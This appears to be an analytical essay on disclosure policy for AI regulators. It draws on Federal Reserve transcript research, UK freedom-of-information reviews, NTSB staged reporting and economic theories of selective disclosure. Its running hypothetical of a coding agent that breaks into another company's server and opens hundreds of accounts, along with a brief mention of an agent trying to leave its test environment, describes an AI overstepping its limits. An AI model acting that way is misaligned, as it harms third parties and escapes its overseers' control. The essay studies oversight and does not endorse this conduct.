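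In the model, publishing the action does harm when one of the two choices makes an adviser look much more able than the other. If danger and safety were equally common, and able advisers were equally good at spotting both, neither answer would look cleverer and the adviser could report honestly in public. The direction of the pressure can also vary. Some circles consider it clever to call a new AI model alarming, while others consider it clever to say the alarm is overdone.

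The result also depends on what experts know about their own ability. The adviser in Prat's model doesn't know his. When Prat let the adviser have some idea of it, the pressure to conform weakened but the main results held. In other models that Hansen and colleagues review, experts who know they are skilled contradict expectations to prove it, and publicity makes that worse.

### Do incident data count as consequences?

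The model maps only partly onto AI policy. A direct mapping would treat incident records and test results as consequences, which an agency should publish, and options papers as actions, which it should withhold. This works for data on the results of the agency's own decisions. If the agency orders closer monitoring and the developer's agents break into three more servers that year, those incidents are consequences of the decision, and publishing them gives the agency a reason to choose well next time.

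Most incident data are different, because the incident comes before the agency's decision. The logs of the original break-in describe the problem the agency faced, not how well the agency handled it. Publishing them lets the public form its own idea of what a competent agency would do, and the agency may then act to match that expectation. The logs may still be worth publishing, since outsiders can use them to find errors, but Prat's model can't show this benefit because it assumes nobody outside the agency has useful knowledge.

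In the model, the public also doesn't see the decision, but an AI agency normally can't hide it. If the agency suspends a product, for example, the public will notice. Once the public can see both the decision and the outcome, the head of the agency is in the case that Prat considered harmful, even if the agency's options papers stay confidential. Withholding the papers protects only the staff who wrote them, and only from outsiders, since their boss has read them.

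Some decisions also have no visible consequences. If the agency suspends a model, nobody finds out what the model would have done, so nobody can show that the suspension was unnecessary. If the public judged the agency only by counting incidents, the agency would have a reason to suspend models too often.

Publishing the consequences of decisions can backfire even when those consequences are visible. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) showed that an expert whom others judge by results may pick whichever action is most likely to be right, which is a poor rule when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. Suppose an adviser's tests suggest a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Clearing it will be right four times out of five, so an adviser who cares about a reputation for accuracy will clear it. But if missing a dangerous model is fifty times as harmful as delaying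 a safe one, the public would much prefer a delay. Fox and Van Weelden also found that when people start out nearly certain which state the world is in, the principal should see either the action or its consequences, not both. AI accidents may well do far more harm than unnecessary delays, which seriously limits the use of Prat's paper to argue for publishing incident data.

Published figures can also become targets. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* describes how the rating site Charity Navigator scored charities on how little they spent on overhead. Many specialists think this is a bad measure, though it looks sensible to people who know little about charities. Charities had to chase it anyway, instead of hiring the right people. A regulator or developer under pressure to report fewer incidents could similarly find reasons to count fewer events as incidents.

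People need incident data to protect themselves and to check on the agency, so none of this is a reason to keep it secret. But the case for publication has to rest on those uses, because Prat's result covers only a small part of what an agency would publish.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

The best evidence on frankness comes from an unplanned change in disclosure at the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates at about eight meetings a year. When every seat is filled, its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. All of them speak, but only twelve vote at a time. Since the 1970s staff had taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, with Congress pressing the Federal Reserve to open up, most members learned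 that staff had kept near-verbatim transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings.

Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they believed their words would stay private with what they said once they knew others would read them. The change surprised nearly all of the speakers and was unrelated to how well the debates were going.

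The Federal Open Market Committee's official votes are of little use for measuring disagreement because members nearly always vote together. Meade (2005) instead read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded when members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Voting members voiced disagreement 11.8% of the time, and non-voting members 19.3% of the time.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these records from 72 meetings to test for a chilling effect. They found that members voiced less disagreement with the chair once they knew about the transcripts. Meade and Stasavage (2004), in a paper with the same title, had reported the same for members' views on the "bias", the committee's leaning on its next move. Greenspan had predicted this effect. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as the economy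 becoming easier to read or the committee wanting to look united.

Hansen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of publicity from other changes by comparing Federal Reserve members with each other. A newcomer has a reputation to make, while a veteran of twenty years has much less to prove, so publicity should affect the newcomer more. Anything that changes the whole meeting, such as a recession, affects both and drops out of the comparison. The researchers studied the 19 people serving when the news broke, from four years before to four years after, and used software to count their words, questions and numbers and to sort their speech into topics.

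They also analyze each meeting in two parts. In the first discussion, members describe the state of the economy, usually from material they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan sets out his preferred policy and the others respond, so members improvise more. The table shows how much more the change affected a newcomer than a colleague with about 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

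| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Topics | Less like colleagues' topics | Fewer topics |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more, bringing more data and some topics that their colleagues weren't discussing. Hansen and colleagues call this the *discipline effect*. They also describe a *conformity effect*, in which newcomers spoke less often, asked half as many questions as the earlier average, and agreed more with the chair when the committee discussed what it should do.

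The evidence for conformity is weaker on dissent than on participation. The 3.5% effect was no longer statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues sorted the speech into 70 topics rather than 40. When they applied their own design to Meade and Stasavage's original measure of dissent, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. The drop in questions held up in most of their checks, so I'd put more weight on it.

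To compare the effects of discipline and conformity, Hansen and colleagues needed to measure how useful members' contributions were. They borrowed an idea from web search, where a page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. They counted a member as influential if other influential members later took up the same topics. After 1993 newcomers became more influential. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4%, depending on the measure of similarity. The researchers concluded that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, and probably stronger.

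Influence in this study means that colleagues took up the subjects a newcomer raised, and they can take up a bad idea as easily as a good one. Hansen and colleagues say their result does not by itself show that monetary policy improved.

Members may also have moved their real arguments out of the room. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chair used to visit governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. If private talks had replaced open debate, the transcripts would show less disagreement even though members disagreed as much as ever. Hansen and colleagues tested this by looking only at the regional presidents, because the governors share buildings with the chair. The effects got stronger, so private conversations in Washington probably don't explain them, though the presidents could still have talked with the chair by phone.

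### Newer work on the same event

Iaryczower and colleagues studied a much longer period, covering 347 meetings and 5,570 individual recommendations from 1970 to 2008. Like Meade and Stasavage, they found that members disagreed with the chair less often after 1993. Governors' rate of disagreement fell by about ten percentage points from 29%, while presidents' fell by much less.

They then asked whether the recommendations got better. The right interest rate can't be observed, so they built a statistical model in which the economy is either in a boom or a recession and each member gets imperfect information about which. They used the pattern of recommendations to estimate each member's accuracy, policy leanings and concern for reputation. They could then work out how often members would have been right if the transcripts had been public throughout, or secret throughout.

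Publicity made members less accurate in booms and more accurate in recessions, but it raised the estimated chance of a correct recommendation overall. The gain came mainly from members holding back their biases. Those who habitually wanted higher rates shifted toward lower ones, and those who wanted lower rates shifted toward higher ones, because they wanted to look like impartial experts. Less disagreement therefore need not mean worse advice, since some of the lost disagreement may have reflected bias.

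They also found a drawback, which was that under publicity the regional presidents' recommendations followed unemployment in their own districts more closely, presumably because people at home could now see whether their president had spoken up for them. Using their model, they estimate that this made the presidents' advice less accurate.

These findings depend on a model that treats every member as either a perfect expert or someone with partial information, and that correctly predicts about 70% of individual recommendations. They are good evidence against assuming that publicity must damage decisions, but weaker evidence that publicity improves them.

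The Bank of England has used a compromise that fits the findings of Hansen and colleagues quite well. Its rate-setters came to spend the first day of a meeting in open debate and the second reading prepared statements of their positions. In 2015, after a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, after a delay. Publication gives members a reason to prepare their arguments, and the confidential first day lets them raise ideas that may turn out to be bad. Ellen Meade, whose data these studies use, told Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that she expected Warsh to seek more open debate inside the Federal Reserve's own meetings.

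### Did freedom of information make British officials less frank?

The UK's Freedom of Information Act, which came into full force in 2005, offers a closer comparison for an ordinary government agency than central banks do. Researchers at University College London's Constitution Unit studied its effects on central government, partly by interviewing officials. In a 2010 book on the results, Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover reported little sign that the Act had made advice less frank or records thinner. Where records had got worse, officials tended to blame other things, such as lack of time and fear of leaks. Some thought it was more dangerous to have no record to defend a decision than to have to release one.

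Senior politicians and former officials have often claimed that the UK's Freedom of Information Act has a chilling effect, making officials less frank in internal policy discussions. The House of Commons Justice Committee heard from several of them when it reviewed the Act in 2012, and said it could not conclude with any certainty that there had been a chilling effect. The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, which the government set up under Lord Burns, gave the concern more weight in 2016. It recommended stronger legal protection for internal policy discussions, including after a decision has been made. The government chose not to change the law.

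These reviews disagreed partly because the question is hard to answer with interviews. An official who has stopped writing frank memos may not admit it, and the files don't show which memos went unwritten. A former minister who dislikes the Act, meanwhile, has reason to blame it for bad advice. Nobody in the UK had a full record of what people said before they knew that anyone was listening, as the Federal Reserve researchers did. I read the British evidence as ruling out a collapse in candor, but not a modest decline.

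### What carries over to AI agencies

The finding that probably transfers best is that publicity affects prepared analysis and open discussion differently. When staff at an AI agency write up a test or estimate how many accounts an agent reached, their work resembles the first half of an FOMC meeting, and the prospect of publication should make them more careful. Australia's rule that the deliberative exemption does not cover expert reports on tests fits this well. When staff discuss whether to suspend a model, publicity is more likely to keep junior people quiet. AI agencies are new, so few of their staff can have spent long careers regulating AI, and both effects could be large.

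The incentive to prepare might be even stronger at an AI agency than at the Federal Reserve. Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that effort mattered much at the Fed, because governors and presidents have large staffs to prepare for them. A small AI agency may have two people who understand a given test, so it matters a lot if one of them hasn't read the logs.

AI evaluators may be cautious for different reasons than FOMC members, though. FOMC members mostly want other economists, markets and politicians to think well of them, while a specialist who tests AI models for a government may hope to work next for one of the companies that make them. Publishing the specialist's advice could discourage them from recommending a suspension, but keeping it secret could hide that they were going easy on a future employer. Nobody has measured which happens more often.

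The Federal Reserve's transcripts also identify every speaker, and the research depends on this because its whole explanation is about individual reputations. An options paper usually goes out in the name of an office. Publishing one without naming its writers should put less pressure on individuals, although colleagues and journalists could often guess who wrote it. None of these studies tested unsigned papers.

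FOMC members also knew that publication was certain and five years away, whereas an official at an AI agency knows only that someone might request the file, that a lawyer might withhold part of it, and that a court might order its release. Some officials will ignore that risk, and others will write as if the file were about to be published. The British interviews are the better guide here, and they suggest that most people carry on much as before.

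The Federal Reserve gets new figures on inflation and unemployment every month, so outsiders can eventually judge whether its decisions were sensible. An AI agency may make a handful of important decisions a year and never learn how the rejected options would have worked out. Without reliable outcomes to judge the agency by, the public has to rely more on its reasons. That weakens the case for withholding the options after the agency has decided, even if there was a good case for doing so beforehand.

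## Releasing facts first and deliberations later

If options papers need protection mainly until the decision, and the facts of an incident don't need to wait that long, an agency can publish the facts first and the papers later. Each release then needs a triggering event, and the choice of event matters because an official who can delay the event can also delay the release.

### How accident investigators publish in stages

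The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It works out the probable cause and recommends changes, but it doesn't decide who is liable.

The NTSB's *Media Resources* page describes the order in which the agency publishes information. While investigators are at the scene, a spokesperson briefs reporters on the facts without commenting on what they mean. About a month after the accident, the agency issues a preliminary report containing only facts collected at the scene. Once investigators finish gathering evidence, the agency opens a public *docket*, a file that includes interview transcripts and lab reports. Staff then analyze the evidence, and the final report gives the findings, the probable cause and most of the recommendations. According to the NTSB's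 *The Investigative Process*, the agency tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months.

The public therefore sees the evidence before the conclusions. Skores (2026) reported in *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* that, after a UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville in November 2025, the NTSB opened a docket with thousands of pages of reports during a hearing the following May. Once the NTSB publishes its findings, anyone can compare them with the evidence and see what the investigators left out.

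Each stage has a different trigger. The preliminary report is due on a set schedule, so a slow investigation doesn't delay it much. The docket opens when investigators finish collecting evidence, and they partly control when that happens. The NTSB normally issues recommendations with the final report, but it can issue urgent ones at any point, so a warning about an unsafe plane doesn't have to wait a year for the agency to complete its analysis.

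Company confidentiality could easily block the early release of facts, so the NTSB has the power to override it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) allows the agency to publish confidential commercial information when necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, after giving the company at least 10 days' notice. An AI agency would need a similar power, because a developer could mark all its logs confidential.

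The comparison with AI is limited because the NTSB can only make recommendations. Its internal debates are therefore about causes and advice. An agency that can suspend a model has options that are more sensitive, and companies have more reason to want to see them early.

### Who may speak in the meantime

The NTSB relies on outside experts, many of them from the companies under investigation. It can make a company or public body a *party* to an investigation if that organization's employees or products were involved and the organization can supply technical staff. Parties help to collect facts but take no part in the NTSB's analysis.

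In return for taking part in an NTSB investigation, parties accept restrictions under section 831.13 of the federal transport regulations. They must promptly give the NTSB the information they obtain, and may not release it before the NTSB does. They can share it internally with staff who need it to fix a safety problem. The investigator in charge must approve any other release of facts, including a notice to customers. Under the NTSB's agreement with the parties, the investigator also decides when the restrictions end. A party that disagrees with the direction of the inquiry can send the agency its own proposed findings.

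Boeing broke these rules in 2024. On January 5 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later, and by March the NTSB had reminded the company to protect investigative information. On June 25 Elizabeth Lund, a senior vice president, gave a media briefing about quality at Boeing's factories. She disclosed unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause.

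In a letter to Boeing's chief executive two days later, the NTSB (2024) wrote that some of what Lund disclosed was either inaccurate or unknown to its investigators. It objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for whoever was responsible for the door plug work, when its purpose was to find the cause. It also mentioned another incident, involving a 737 Max's rolling motion in flight. Boeing's chief engineer had said that the motion had nothing to do with design or manufacturing, but the NTSB was still investigating and hadn't ruled out either.

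The NTSB let Boeing remain a party to the investigation but cut off its access to the information investigators were producing. It also said it would subpoena the company to appear at an August hearing, where Boeing could not question other participants, and it informed the Department of Justice. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) explains that Boeing had also broken the agreement by analyzing facts that were already public. Boeing apologized, and *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information* (Swezey, 2024) quotes its admission that some comments "overstepped the NTSB's role as the source of investigative information".

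Having one official account is useful because a company that chooses which facts to release first can shape how people understand the accident before the investigators have checked anything. But the rule also gives the NTSB a near monopoly on information about the investigation, which is tolerable because the agency publishes on a fairly predictable schedule. If an AI agency silenced a developer and then published nothing, the public would know less than if the agency had left the developer alone.

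The sanction would also be weaker in AI. Boeing lost access it wanted to the evidence as investigators assembled it. An AI developer already holds nearly all the records of an incident, so the agency usually needs the developer's information more than the developer needs the agency's. The developer also can't wait for an investigator's approval to notify customers when other companies have to change their passwords that afternoon.

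A narrower rule would probably suit AI incidents better. The developer could warn customers and publish facts at any time, as long as the agency received those facts no later than the public did. The developer would have to withhold only its claims about the cause until the agency had published the evidence. The agency would need a legal penalty to enforce this, since losing access would do the developer little harm.

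### When protection for options ends

Governments and central banks differ considerably on which event ends the secrecy of options papers. The table compares their rules for cases where officials reach a decision and cases where they never do.

| Rule | After a decision | If nobody decides | Who can delay release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | Internal opinions stay closed only if release would do serious harm | The harm test covers all papers on the matter, normally for 30 years at most | The institution, subject to a court or ombudsman |
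| Canadian cabinet discussion papers | Protection ends when the decision is public, or 4 years after an unpublished decision | 20 years | The cabinet, by not announcing its decision |
| New Zealand cabinet papers | 30 business days | No deadline | The responsible minister |
| US Federal Reserve | Minutes after 3 weeks; transcripts and staff options after about 5 years | The same, since even leaving rates alone is a decision | The Federal Reserve, by changing its policy |
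| US deliberative process privilege | Can continue after the decision | 25 years | The agency, subject to a court |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) gives people a right to documents held by the EU's main institutions. Under Article 4(3), an institution that has not yet decided a matter must refuse access to a related document if release would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. This covers documents the institution wrote for internal use and those it received from outside. After the decision, the same test applies only to opinions for internal use in deliberations. A company's submission or a table of test results would therefore lose this protection once the institution decides, while a frank staff memo could keep it.

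The institution must also release any part of a document that no exception covers. Protection lasts only as long as the content justifies it, up to a maximum of 30 years, but it can last longer for privacy, commercial interests and classified material.

EU judges have required institutions to apply the harm test properly even before they reach a decision. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), Emilio De Capitani asked for tables from trilogues, the closed meetings in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate a law. The tables concerned a law on Europol, the EU's police agency, and Parliament refused to release parts of them. The General Court held that no general presumption of secrecy applied to such tables, even though the legislative procedure was still going on.

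The harm test is weaker when an institution can cite harm to future decisions. In one refusal letter, the Council of the European Union withheld a document on a matter it had already decided because it said release "would harm future decision-making on similar issues". An institution can make that argument about almost any frank paper, and the argument is as strong in year 20 as in year one. The Council also wrote that it could not release any part of the document because the contents formed "an inseparable whole".

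Canada's rule is much more mechanical. Section 69 of the *Access to Information Act* (Government of Canada, 1985) excludes cabinet records from the public's right of access for 20 years. Discussion papers, which give ministers background, analysis and policy options, lose this exclusion once the decision is public, or four years after the decision if it is not made public, though the Act's other exemptions can still apply. Memoranda containing proposals or recommendations stay excluded for the full 20 years, so a cautious official could keep an analysis closed by putting it in a memorandum. The Act was under review in mid-2026, when FIPA (2026), a British Columbia group that campaigns for freedom of information, made a submission to the review.

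New Zealand publishes cabinet papers without waiting for a request. A 2023 circular from DPMC, the prime minister's department, requires publication within 30 business days of the cabinet's final decision unless there is a good reason to withhold or delay. Each paper must state whether the minister intends to release it and, if not, why. Officials are also supposed to write papers so that sensitive passages can be removed easily. This is much easier than separating facts from advice after a paper is written.

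The weakness of this approach is that ministers control the release of their own papers, as the Public Service Commission (2025) confirmed in reply to an information request. One accepted reason for delay is that further decisions are pending. This is almost always true of government policy, so a minister who wants more time can usually find a reason.

The Federal Reserve separates facts from deliberations mainly by release date. Its *Transcripts and other historical materials* page describes the Beige Book, a collection of reports on local economic conditions that comes out about two weeks before each rate-setting meeting. The Federal Reserve announces its decision after the meeting and publishes the minutes three weeks later. That lag still held in 2026, when the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15-16, 2026* (2026) came out on October 7. Transcripts and the staff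 paper on policy alternatives come out after about five years.

Members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee submit economic forecasts four times a year, and the Fed publishes a summary on the day of the policy decision. It releases the individual forecasts five years later. For the years up to 2015, it waited ten years to release the key linking each forecast to a member. An AI agency could similarly publish its analysts' risk estimates early and their names years later.

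Nobody has shown that five years is the right delay. The Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* page, last updated in 2017, justifies the delay as protecting a candid exchange of views. It lists longer delays of eight years at the Bank of England, ten at the Bank of Japan and 20 at the European Central Bank. The Federal Reserve may soon change its practice. Kevin Warsh, now its chair, has set up task forces whose subjects include the minutes and transcripts, and he expected recommendations by the end of 2026, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*. Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, wants the transcripts and staff papers published sooner (Koroes 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*).

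Under US law, the papers behind a decision generally don't become public automatically once it is made, although a staff paper loses its deliberative protection if the agency adopts it as its explanation. In 2016, Congress barred agencies from using the deliberative process privilege for records created 25 years or more before the date of the request. Because the period starts when a record is created, an agency can't extend it by failing to decide. But the long wait makes this limit of little use to someone who wants to know why a regulator let a particular AI model stay on the market.

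### A schedule for an AI incident

Suppose the developer of the coding agent that logged in to another company's server reports the break-in to the agency on day 0, and the agency's head orders closer monitoring on day 70. The agency could publish on the schedule below.

| Date | What the agency publishes |
|---|---|
| Any time | Warnings to people who need to act |
| Day 30 | Timeline, counts with their definitions, test scores so far, and a list of what staff have not verified |
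| End of fact-gathering, or day 180 if that is sooner | Logs and test records |
| The decision (day 70) | The decision and the reasons for it |
| 30 business days after the decision (about day 112) | The options paper, including the rejected options and their costs |
| Day 365, if there is still no decision | The latest version of the options paper, and a statement that the agency has not decided |

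A 30-day deadline for publishing the facts roughly matches the NTSB's timeline for preliminary reports. Software logs are quicker to collect than wreckage, so an agency might publish sooner, but staff need time to check the developer's account against the records of the company whose server the agent entered. That company should get the facts without waiting. If the agency makes its decision before day 30, it should publish the facts at the same time, because nobody can judge its reasons without them.

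The time limit runs from the date the developer reports the incident, because agency staff can't choose that date. A developer might report late, so the notice should also say when the break-in happened and when the developer discovered it.

The schedule applies only to material withheld to protect deliberations. If the agency withholds a passage for another reason, it should mark the gap, state the reason and give a date for reviewing the decision.

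The extra 30 business days after the decision give staff time to remove personal details and trade secrets from the options paper. They also create a risk that journalists will have lost interest by the time the agency publishes the alternatives. Publishing the main reasons with the decision lessens this problem, and a well-prepared agency could publish everything on the same day.

A US agency could adopt most of this without a new law, because Exemption 5 allows but doesn't require an agency to withhold its advice. But a later agency head could drop the schedule just as easily. A statute would be more durable and could also give the agency the NTSB's power to publish commercial information when the public needs it.

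### Why the schedule needs a fallback date

If an options paper can be released only after a decision, an official who wants to keep it confidential has a reason not to decide. Delay doesn't require dishonesty, since the file may sit in a queue while the agent keeps running. This has the same effect as deciding to do nothing, but it creates no document that anyone can request. Officials can also decide informally, as arguably happened in the *Sierra Club* case.

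The Canadian rule has this problem because it keeps a discussion paper secret for 20 years if ministers avoid a decision, but for only four if they make one and don't make it public.

Queensland, Australia, has a better trigger for publication. According to the Queensland Government's *7.0 Proactive release of Cabinet Material*, the government publishes documents within 30 business days of the cabinet considering them, so a paper can come out even if ministers reach no conclusion. The government's *7.2 Timeline for proactive release*, however, allows more time if, for instance, the cabinet has not yet approved the version for publication.

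Another drawback of starting the clock when senior officials consider a paper is that an AI agency's staff could keep the options paper in draft and never send it to the agency's head. The schedule above therefore counts the fallback from the developer's report and covers the latest version of the paper, finished or not.

The main argument against a fallback date is that the options may still be under consideration. The agency might be waiting for another country's regulator or negotiating with the developer, and publication would reveal how far it was prepared to go. It might also rush a bad decision to beat the deadline. These are real risks, so the agency's head should be able to extend the period once, say by six months, by publishing a reason. A second extension would make the fallback date meaningless. The one-year period is a judgment, meant to give the agency time to run tests and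 argue about them while being short enough that people may still be using the model when the paper comes out.

### When early facts turn out to be wrong

The most common objection to publishing facts by day 30 is that some will be wrong. Logs arrive late, companies use different time zones, and two teams may count the same account twice. The NTSB complained in its letter to Boeing that it has to "correct the record" when incorrect information gets out, and that this confuses people. On this view, an agency that publishes early loses credibility when it later withdraws incorrect numbers.

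But Boeing's errors came from an executive speculating about the cause, which the NTSB leaves until last. A preliminary report that contains only checked facts gives the agency much less to retract. The NTSB also warns journalists not to guess the cause from a preliminary report, because it contains only some of the evidence. Waiting to publish has a drawback too, because people spread rumors in the meantime, as cryptographers did in December 2026.

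The agency can correct the remaining mistakes in public. If it reports in the day-30 notice that the agent opened 312 accounts, and later finds 28 more in a cloud provider's logs, it should add a dated entry with the new total of 340 and the reason for the change, and leave the old figure visible. OpenAI added dated updates to its account of the Hugging Face break-in. In general aviation, the final report replaces the preliminary one, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Accident* page. An AI agency should keep both, so that readers can see whether the early figures tended to err in the developer's favor.

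Corrections can't undo every mistake. US law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio, but the UPS docket included an image of the sound frequencies in the recording, which investigators had made to identify a ringing noise. Scott Manley, an engineer with a YouTube channel, pointed out that people could probably turn the image back into sound. NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* reports that a businessman with no knowledge of audio did so in about ten minutes with AI tools, and that other people put their versions online.

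The NTSB responded to one unsafe image by closing public access to the dockets for all its thousands of investigations, including those unrelated to the image, while it reviewed the material. It later reopened most of the dockets, but was still reviewing 41 at the end of May 2026.

AI logs pose a similar risk. They may contain passwords, customers' data or enough detail to repeat the attack, and better tools may later recover information that staff thought they had removed. These risks are a reason to publish the facts first and the logs later. The agency can publish times and counts from the logs in its own tables on day 30. Before releasing the raw files, it should ask someone outside the investigation to try to recover what staff removed.

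## How a truthful but partial disclosure can mislead

An agency that publishes facts early still has to choose which facts, and so does a developer writing a system card. Suppose the developer of the coding agent runs 30 new tests after the break-in, and the agent behaves well in 24 of them. A system card that describes those 24 in detail and leaves out the other six contains no false statement, but its readers will think better of the agent than the developer does. Securities law makes companies liable for some half-truths. Economists have asked why anybody would be fooled, since readers know that the developer chose what to publish.

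### Why silence should give a bad result away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie on the label but can say as little as he likes. If the label says "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number.

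Economists call this *unravelling*. To apply it to AI, suppose that a model's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that every developer is known to have tested its model. Readers might at first assume that a silent developer has an average model, worth 0.5. Every developer with a better result then publishes it. The unpublished results are now all below 0.5 and average 0.25, so developers with results above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only the developer of the worst model has not published, and it gains nothing by staying silent.

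Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman facing a buyer, and noted that the model also fits a regulated firm facing its regulator. The conclusion holds only if the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's results. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. So if a developer is known to have run 40 benchmarks and publishes five, a reader should assume that the other 35 scores are no higher than the lowest of the five. A reader who doesn't know about the 40 can't infer this. Milgrom suggested that others study a buyer who can't verify how many results exist.

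### When nobody knows whether the test exists

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In the better-known one, investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors may think they have nothing to disclose.

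This can be worked out with the same models of quality 0 to 1. Suppose that a developer has a test result with probability q, and otherwise knows no more than the public. Developers with results above some threshold t publish, and those with results below t stay silent. The silent group contains two kinds of developer:

- A share 1 − q of all developers have no result. Their models have an average quality of 1/2.
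- A share q × t of all developers have a result below t. Their models have an average quality of t/2.

Readers who understand this will estimate a silent developer's model at the average for the whole group:

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing, which earns an estimate of t, and staying silent, which earns the group average. Setting the average equal to t and multiplying out gives (1 − q)t + qt² = (1 − q)/2 + qt²/2, which simplifies to:

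(q/2)t² + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)). Since every quality is equally likely, developers hide a share t of existing results.

| Chance that a developer has a result (q) | Threshold below which results stay hidden (t) | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
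| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

When half of developers have a result, they hide about 41% of those results. If a model scores only 0.05 and its developer says nothing, readers estimate its score at 0.41. This hurts developers who have no result, because readers also estimate their models at 0.41, when the true average is 0.5. When 90% of developers have a result, they still hide about a quarter of the results.

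Smith suggests in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that Dye's model fits drug trials, where investors may not know whether a company has results yet. The model fits AI evaluations at least as well, since a developer can run a test in an afternoon without telling anyone.

### What a public list of tests can do

A public list of the tests that each developer has run would remove the uncertainty about testing without revealing any scores. For a developer on the list, q equals 1, the equation reduces to t²/2 = 0, and the threshold falls to zero. Readers can treat a listed test with no published result as a bad result, so the developer has a strong reason to publish. Readers no longer suspect a developer that isn't on the list of hiding a bad result, and their estimate for it rises to 0.5. The list therefore achieves much of what publishing the results would, as long as each test goes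 on it before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, the developer could leave out the embarrassing tests.

Research on drug trials supports this but finds a drawback. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* models companies that choose which trials to run and report. It finds that a compulsory register of trials, combined with a voluntary database of results, can make all trials and results public. But companies gain less from a trial when they can't hide a bad outcome, so they run fewer. The paper concludes that a voluntary database alone is better in principle. It gives the register only qualified support, for cases where doctors can't correctly predict which trials companies will run. An AI developer that had to list every test might likewise avoid testing for the dangers it most fears finding. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring everyone to run a minimum set of tests.

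Unravelling can also fail when publication is costly, even if everyone knows that the result exists. In a model that Smith describes, a firm publishes only when the gain exceeds a fixed cost c. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the firm hides results below 2c, so if publishing costs 0.1 on that scale, it hides results below 0.2. In AI the cost often varies with the result. A detailed report of a hacking test helps attackers more when the model hacked well, so security can be a good reason to hide the results that alarm people most. A reader who sees a gap in the list then can't tell whether the developer withheld a result for security or because it was embarrassing, unless the developer gives its reason for each gap.

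Developers sometimes publish bad news voluntarily. Smith points out that company managers often do, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a firm may systematically reveal unfavorable news when outsiders are unsure how much disclosure costs it.

### Readers are less suspicious than the theory assumes

In Dye's model, readers overrate some AI models with no published results and underrate others, but they are right on average because they allow correctly for withheld information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested whether people do this in an experiment where senders chose whether to disclose information to receivers. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback about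 what had been withheld. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected less suspicion withheld more.

Suppose readers draw no conclusion when a developer publishes no score, and assume the model's quality is 0.5. Every developer with a lower result will then hide it. If 90% of developers have a result, the models without published scores will have an average quality of about 0.3, well below what readers assume. People who read system cards seldom learn to be more skeptical, because they rarely find out what a missing score was.

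### Missing denominators

A developer might report that its agent tried to leave the test environment three times. This would be alarming in ten runs and much less so in ten thousand, but readers can't tell from the count alone how many runs there were.

To interpret a percentage in a report, the reader needs to know what went into the total. Suppose that testers send a model 1,000 harmful requests. The provider's filter blocks 400 of them, and the model gives unsafe answers to 60 of the other 600. The unsafe rate is 6% if the blocked requests count as tests and 10% if they don't. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an audit of nine models, states that it counts blocked requests and empty answers as covered. A different rule would be defensible too, but a reader who doesn't know which rule a report uses can't compare its rate with another report's.

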